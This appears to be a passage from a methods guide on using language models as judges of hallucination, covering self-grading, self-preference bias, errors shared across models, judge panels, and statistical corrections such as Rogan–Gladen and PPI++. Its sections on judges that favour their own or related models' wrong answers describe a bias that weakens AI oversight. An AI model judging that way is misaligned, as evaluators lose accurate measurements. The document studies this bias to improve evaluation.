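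The argument for self-grading is that checking can be easier than answering. Solving a hard Sudoku takes a lot of work, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers. A model also has some information about whether its answers are correct, as early experiments with P(True) found, while a different judge has only the text.

The Sudoku argument doesn't apply well to facts. To check the date 1981, a judge needs information about which long bridges opened after 1937, and the generator lacked that information when it wrote the answer.

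### Models checking their own answers

In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Song (2026) recounts this result in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, along with a later analysis by Kamoi and colleagues, who found that the models failed at the first step of correction because they were bad at finding their errors.

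The broadest test since then is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who used 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They measured a judge's usefulness by its *verifier gain*:

> verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 84 accepted answers, 75% are right, a gain of 5 points over the generator's 70%. A judge that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 70% of the time, but its gain is zero.

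Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Part of the reason may be that recent reasoning models check their work before they answer, which leaves few errors that the same model could catch in a second check. Lu and colleagues searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

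Judges helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with questions that depend on recalling facts, as the Sudoku example would suggest. This makes them less useful for measuring factual hallucination, where nearly all the questions depend on recall.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested the knowledge-gap argument more directly, though with questions about medical images instead of facts. Six small open models answered the questions and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

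The researchers then hid the original answer and had the model answer the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it, so seeing the old answer explains only some of the failures.

Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

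When the models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up correct, depending on the dataset. The figures would probably be less extreme for ordinary questions, since the same kind of judge accepted far fewer wrong answers about general images than about medical ones.

A more specific check can improve self-grading. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. A full method based on this idea accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method in which the model judged without seeing the original answer.

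*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar approach for text, in which a model writes check questions that someone could answer without seeing its solution. This improved corrections for six of eight models, although recall, the share of target cases the check identified, rose only from 55% to 59%. For the bridge answer, a good question would be "Which bridge had the longest main span in 1970?", but the generator would still need to know the answer.

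### Separating self-preference from a hard question

A judge may also favour its own answers for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them. Models that were better at recognising their summaries preferred them more strongly. These findings suggest that a judge could be biased towards its own answers even when nobody tells it who wrote them.

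Early measurements of self-preference didn't account for differences in answer quality. A strong model that chooses its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time may just be right. Later researchers counted only the cases where the judge's own answer was worse, but these cases often involve questions that are hard for the judge, so it might have chosen the worse answer whoever wrote it.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. What looks like self-preference in Gemini may therefore only mean that its mistakes were harder to find.

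Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a comparison they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline:

1. Find a question where the judge's own answer is worse than another model's reference answer.
2. Have the judge choose between the two, and record the probability it gives to its own answer.
3. Replace its answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
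4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Suppose a judge gives its own false date for the bridge a 60% chance of being the better answer, and gives another model's false date 50%. Only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge would give the other 50 points regardless of which model wrote the answer.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results were:

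| Test | Judge | Average probability for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 12.3 points |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| News summaries (CNN) | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

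On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries less support than they gave other models' worse summaries.

This is a strong criticism of the earlier measurements, but it doesn't account for all of the bias. On TruthfulQA, the closest of these tests to hallucination, the bias fell by 68% on average, leaving about a third. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also still showed a clear preference on several tests. Having a judge reason before its verdict, as an earlier study recommended, reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

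The matching is somewhat loose, because two answers can both lose to the reference and still differ in quality. When the researchers used only third-model answers that made the same mistake as the judge, they got similar but noisier results. For the more subjective tasks, including TruthfulQA, they also relied on other models to decide which answer was better.

A judge that prefers its own false answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge has still missed a hallucination, but the cause of the mistake affects which other judge would help. Almost any other judge should help if the first was biased towards its own output, but a lack of knowledge requires a judge with more knowledge, or at least different knowledge.

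This may also explain why Jin and colleagues found a strong effect while Roytburg and colleagues found little. A model assigned its own wrong answer enough probability to generate it, but it might never have generated another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge could therefore accept more of its own errors without recognising them as its own.

### Self-preference when the answers are equally good

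Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. It had to choose its own answer both times for the pair to count:

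> self-preference = share of pairs where it chose its own answer twice − share of comparable pairs where it chose a designated answer by another model twice

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest result, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

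Better models weren't reliably fairer, and related models could differ a lot. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had almost no bias (0.024), while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had a strong bias (0.226). An evaluator who switched from the first to the second would have to test for bias again.

The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had shown it strongly. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat but averaged less than 20% for the other three.

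These results measure which answer a judge picks as better, so they apply only loosely to hallucination. A dull, accurate answer can get the same overall quality score as a lively one with a false date. A judge that scores one answer at a time may also behave differently from one that compares answers.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

A label naming the author can bias a model's scores, even though blind comparisons often find no such bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, to avoid differences in writing style. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

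Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections highly. The overall self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero, after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge harshness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

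They then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored about 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and who had really made it had no significant effect. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

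A smaller test with research proposals gave a similar result for overall quality, but proposals labelled as the judge's own scored slightly lower for feasibility. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on which quality the judge is asked to score, though neither test involved checking facts.

Even so, there is no good reason to tell a judge who wrote an answer. Asking a generator to grade its previous reply in the same conversation effectively labels the reply as its own. Pasting the answer into a new conversation avoids this. Such a label may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's overconfidence in the test by Michael and colleagues, where the prompt presented the answers as the model's own.

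### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but that model may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake on questions that both get wrong. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards.

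| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The second finding is worrying because evaluators normally choose the most accurate judge available.

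Chance is a weak baseline here because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If a question offers 1981 as an option, a model without information about the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge may well pick it. But plausible errors are just as bad for the evaluator, because the judge will be prone to them too.

Kim and colleagues showed the effect on evaluation by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge accepted the errors it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. For example, if the judge's own answer is that the bridge held its record until 1981, it will accept that false date and reject the correct one, 1964.

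Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that received an answer and decided whether it was right. They first measured the similarity of each judge and generator from their answers to multiple-choice questions:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity is about 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

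Nine blind judges assessed 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. Controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

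In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. This put the two models in the wrong order, since Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama got 51%.

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but later tests show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. A panel of judges from three companies may therefore be less varied than it looks, although forecasting isn't the same as judging.

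### Panels of judges

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a hallucination when exactly two judges miss it or all three do:

> 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The panel misses 21.6%, which is 8.4 points lower than a single judge. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel still misses 30%, and the evaluator has paid for two extra judges without reducing the misses.

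| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag if at least two judges do | 21.6% | 30% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Flag if any judge does | 2.7% | 30% | 27.1% | 10% |

Real panels fall between the two cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to how an informed judge compares a claim with a source. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label.

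Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth using a formula from survey statistics:

> effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, independent judges, and three are equivalent to about 1.7. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Under a simple model in which the judges either all share one verdict or all judge independently, the panel in the example would miss about 25% of hallucinations.

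The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is useful, but a unanimous panel of nine sounds much safer than it is. (Some of the items were ones that people had disagreed about, so a few of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.)

The panel scored 72.0% on the main set of items, barely above its best judge's 71.8%. On two other sets it scored 77.7% and 88.7%, below the best single judge on each (84.2% and 91.2%). On the legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best model (84.3% against 90.5%), even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions.

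Even when judges' errors are independent, a panel can do worse than its best member. If one judge misses 10% of hallucinations and two others each miss 40%, a majority vote misses 20.8%, because the two weaker judges can outvote the better one. But an evaluator doesn't know which judge is best without labelled answers, and a panel at least avoids relying entirely on the worst.

A second judge is most useful when it finds errors the first one misses. Song had models review 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

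The experiment probably also makes self-grading look better than it would be for hallucinations, because the errors were planted and weren't things Claude believed when it wrote the text. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original model output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

### When judges agree with the models and people don't

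Agreement between models can also be misleading when the judges come from different companies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour, such as how often they hedge or refuse. The models then wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the answers, with no judge rating a model from its own company, and 151 people rated a sample.

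For *responsiveness*, which covers how well a model adapts to users and engages with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the answers. An evaluator with only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly accurately.

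The evidence for a shared bias is weak. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for testing several traits. Only one of the five traits, responsiveness, showed the pattern. For verbosity, the models' descriptions correlated more strongly with the human ratings (0.40) than with the judges' (0.20). The judges and people also agreed reasonably well about responsiveness (0.59).

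The study didn't test whether the answers were true, but its result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between a generator and a judge as independent confirmation. If both rate an answer as careful and well supported, they may be responding to writing habits they learned in similar training.

### An order of preference

Finding good evidence should come before choosing a judge, because in tests by Kumar and colleagues a more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. With good evidence, even the model that wrote the output may be an acceptable judge, but Lee and colleagues found conflicts between references and memory, which are a reason to prefer another model.

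When the evidence is weak or missing, a reasonable order is:

1. *A strong model from another company that makes different mistakes from the generator.* The company's name is only a rough guide to this. It is better to compare the two models' errors on a few hundred questions with known answers, using the similarity measure above or just counting shared wrong answers.
2. *A strong model from another company whose errors the evaluator hasn't compared.* It may share many of the generator's errors, but it is still less likely to share them than a close relative.
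3. *A different model from the generator's family.* Lu and colleagues found only slightly larger gains from this than from self-grading.
4. *The generator in a new conversation, with no mention of who wrote the answer.* This can still catch slips, contradictions and arithmetic errors.
5. *The generator in the original conversation.* Song found little difference between this and a new conversation, but starting a new one costs almost nothing and removes the implied label.

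A weak model shouldn't rank high among the candidate judges just because it comes from another company. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. If the generator is far ahead of every other model, self-grading may be the best blind option, but it is likely to miss the false claims the generator is most confident about.

A second judge is worth paying for if it catches hallucinations in labelled answers that the first one misses. A third or fourth from the same few companies is harder to justify, and the money would usually be better spent on evidence or human labels.

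Comparing several generators is also difficult because the strongest judges often come from the same companies as the generators. Contreras had each judge skip its own company's models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different judges then score different generators, so a generator can move up or down the ranking because its judges are lenient or strict.

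## Checking the judge against labelled answers and correcting the rate

An evaluator can find out how lenient or strict a judge is by having people label some of the same answers, and can then use those labels to correct the hallucination rate. However, a judge usually saves less labelling than you might expect from its low price.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the answers the judge will score, including those it doesn't flag. Checking only the flagged answers shows how many flags were right, but not how many hallucinations the judge missed.

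Sometimes it makes sense to check a larger share of the doubtful cases, but then the evaluator has to weight the results. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. A second judge had disputed 11 of these 100, compared with only 11 in 300 of the claims the sample represented. If the experts had found five errors, all among the disputed claims, the miss rate would have been 5% unweighted and 1.7% weighted. The paper reports that ignoring the weights would have overstated its actual miss rate by about the same factor of three.

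The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. The paper acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so biased labellers towards agreeing with it.

Reviewing only the answers where the human and the judge disagree can raise their measured agreement but can't lower it, because nobody looks again at the answers both got wrong. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinations in computer code, the researchers labelled 138 answers without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every answer where they and the judge disagreed. The final agreement was 94%.

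*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a similar review on two existing collections of labelled summaries. Where the models and the original labels conflicted, adjudicators decided that the summary was hallucinated in 83% of cases for one collection and 73% for the other. The models' measured accuracy rose. The original labels probably contained errors, but some of the increase came from reviewing only the disputed cases. Mixing in a random set of undisputed cases, without marking which are which, would make the review fairer.

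The sample also has to contain enough hallucinated answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20. If the judge catches 14 of those 20, its estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The evaluator can keep labelling random answers until there are enough hallucinations, or label extra answers that the judge flagged and weight the results to correct for oversampling them.

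### Why raw agreement misleads

A judge that detects no hallucinations can agree with human labels more often than one that detects most of them. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are hallucinated. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels on 90 answers. A second judge that flags 7 of the 10 hallucinated answers and 9 of the 90 sound ones agrees on 88.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags an answer:

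> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that never flags anything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. For the second judge, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.772, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / 0.228, or about 0.47.

Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If half the answers were hallucinated, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.60 with the same sensitivity (0.70) and specificity (0.90). Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common hallucinations are, because each is calculated from only one kind of answer. They also show whether the judge is more likely to miss a hallucination or to flag an answer that isn't one.

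The direction of the judge's errors can matter a lot even when agreement is high. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with 1,853 human labels from TruthfulQA and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers, but it rejected 83 of 980 right ones (8.5%), typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. With the same error rates, a generator that was wrong 5% of the time would appear wrong 13% of the time, and most of the answers flagged as wrong would be right.

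Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a general version of this point. If a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, the hallucination rate it measures can be up to 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether its mistakes are false alarms or misses. That level of agreement alone guarantees the right order for two models only if they differ by more than 20 points. To guarantee the right order for leading models that differ by only a point or two, the judge would need agreement above 99% on every model.

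### Three comparisons with people

Published comparisons range from almost perfect agreement to almost none, and the judge isn't always the reason.

For *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, a study of fine-tuning, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label 100 answers to TriviaQA questions. GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 99. The annotators also agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) above 0.85. The questions had short, known answers, and the judge's prompt included them, so it only had to recognise a match. This is good evidence that a judge given the answers can grade easy material, but not that GPT-5 mini could spot a false date without a reference. With only 100 answers in the sample, true agreement could plausibly be as low as 95%.

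Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, studied a much harder task. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students and three judge models rated how thoroughly it had carried out each step of the legal test. The judge models agreed with each other moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), but the students barely agreed (0.09). Each judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

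Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. They also point out that the alpha of 0.09 overstates how much the students disagreed. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but because most ratings were near the top of the scale, much of that agreement would be expected by chance, which alpha discounts.

The low alpha also limits how closely any judge's scores could correlate with the students' ratings. If one student's ratings have a reliability of about 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The weak correlations therefore partly reflect noise in the human ratings. The students and the judges did agree on a coarser question, which of three prompts produced the most thorough analysis.

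In the third case, the judge seemed to fail even though the human raters were consistent. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reused the SummEval news summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Averaged over four qualities, scores from the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. For consistency with the source article, the quality closest to hallucination, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.03.

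The crowdworkers tended to agree with each other, and one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others. But the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, so they were useless for comparing systems.

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The experts also rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores in the second, so the groups differed in more than expertise.

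### Choosing the labellers

Labellers need the time and the means to check claims. A person who reads the bridge answer and finds it convincing without checking it has the same limitation as a judge with no reference. Short trivia answers may need only a careful reader with the reference, but medical or legal claims need someone who can follow the sources. The labellers should use the same definition of hallucination as the judge.

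At least two people should independently label some of the same answers. If they often disagree, the evaluator should find out why before concluding that the judge is at fault, since the instructions may be vague or some claims may be impossible to settle. When the aim is to compare generators, Narayanan's results suggest also checking whether the human labels differ between generators at all.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors in the labels carry over into the judge's results. Suppose 20% of answers are hallucinated, and the judge has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The labellers have the same sensitivity and specificity, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. Of every 1,000 answers, the labellers mark 220 as hallucinated, but 40 of those are sound. The judge flags only 164 of the 220, so its sensitivity appears to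 be 0.75. If the labellers and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the judge looks better than it is.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the evaluator has estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests can correct the hallucination rate. The judge's flags come from two sources, hallucinations it catches and sound answers it wrongly flags:

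> flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.60, or 33.3%. The judge misses about 100 hallucinations and raises about 67 false alarms, so the errors partly cancel out.

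The correction has its own uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

> variance = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

*f* is the flagged rate among *n* judged answers, and *h* is the corrected rate. *Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ answers that people labelled hallucinated and *m*₀ that they labelled sound. The three terms in the square brackets account for uncertainty in the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity.

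With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the example gives

> (0.00021 + 0.00040 + 0.00023) / 0.36 ≈ 0.00234

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.048. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 43%. (Lee and colleagues recommend small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels, but they barely change it here.) An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 30% with an interval of 27.2% to 32.8%, which is much narrower and excludes the corrected estimate.

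Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the margin would shrink only from 9.5 points to 8.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Doubling the labels to 200 of each kind would reduce the margin to 7.5 points.

The correction works badly when the judge is weak. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes judges that caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of fault people had found in automated customer transactions. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

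The correction also fails when there are too few labels of one kind. In the recommendation study, people had found only three recommended items that weren't in the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates came out below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a corrected rate of 8% based on three labels would look reasonable.

### How a judge can create a false ranking

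Suppose two generators both hallucinate in 20% of their answers. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but a sensitivity of 0.5 for generator A and 0.8 for generator B, perhaps because the judge has more mistakes in common with A than with B.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Hallucinations flagged | 10% of all answers | 16% of all answers |
| Sound answers flagged | 4% of all answers | 4% of all answers |
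| Measured rate | 14% | 20% |

With 1,000 answers from each generator, an ordinary significance test on this 6-point gap would give p < 0.001, which looks like strong evidence that A is better. Using more answers would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Correcting both rates with the same sensitivity widens the false gap between the generators. If the evaluator pools the labels and uses the average sensitivity, 0.65, the corrected rates are 15% for A and 25% for B, and the gap grows from 6 points to 10. Correcting each rate with the judge's sensitivity on that generator's outputs gives the right answer, 20% for both, but requires separate labels for each generator.

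Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
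| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same correction to both models put the better one 33 points behind, with high confidence. Correcting each model separately with Rogan–Gladen avoided that mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, explained below, correctly put the better model ahead but overstated its lead.

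Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each generator, and the difference between the two values with its interval. In biology, an evaluator who did this would have seen the problem in advance. But an interval that includes zero doesn't make it safe to share labels. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, and the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

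It also helps to count how many wrong labels would erase a small difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for three comparisons based on 600 labels each. Changing seven labels was enough to erase the smallest difference, 2.3 points. If each rate could be wrong by five points, only the largest difference, 16.7 points, was certain to keep its direction.

### Counting repeated ratings

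Repeated ratings of one answer aren't independent. The formula Kohli used to calculate the effective number of judges in a panel also applies to repeated ratings, with *k* as the number of ratings per answer and *r* as the correlation between them.

With a correlation of 0.8, five ratings of one answer give as much information as about 1.2 independent ratings (5 / 4.2). Five ratings of each of three answers therefore equal about 3.6 independent ratings, and treating them as 15 independent ratings would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. Sato's 15 ratings per generator on the tarot prompt have the same structure, though their correlation may differ.

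Claims from the same answer are not independent. One misunderstanding can make several of them false, so 20 claims from each of 50 answers contain less information than 1,000 claims from separate answers. A common solution is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. The program should draw whole answers, with all their claims or ratings. If two generators answered the same questions, it should keep their answers to each question together.

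### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the generator's answers, they also contain a direct estimate of the hallucination rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

> estimated rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

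Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 unlabelled answers (30%). People label another 200 and find 70 hallucinated (35%), while the judge flags 64 of the same 200 (32%). The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate is 30% + 3% = 33%.

If the judge is poor, adding its verdicts can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, *λ*, and chooses the weight that minimises the variance:

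> estimated rate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

The judge flagged slightly more of the labelled answers than of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly more hallucinations than usual. PPI++ lowers the human rate to allow for this. If the judge caught 50 of the 70 hallucinations, the best *λ* is about 0.53, and the estimate is 35% − 0.53 × 2%, or 33.9%. If the judge were no better than guessing, *λ* would be close to zero and the estimate close to the human rate.

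The next table compares the methods when the true rate is one third, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and there are 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled answers:

| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 |
| PPI++ | 5.4 |

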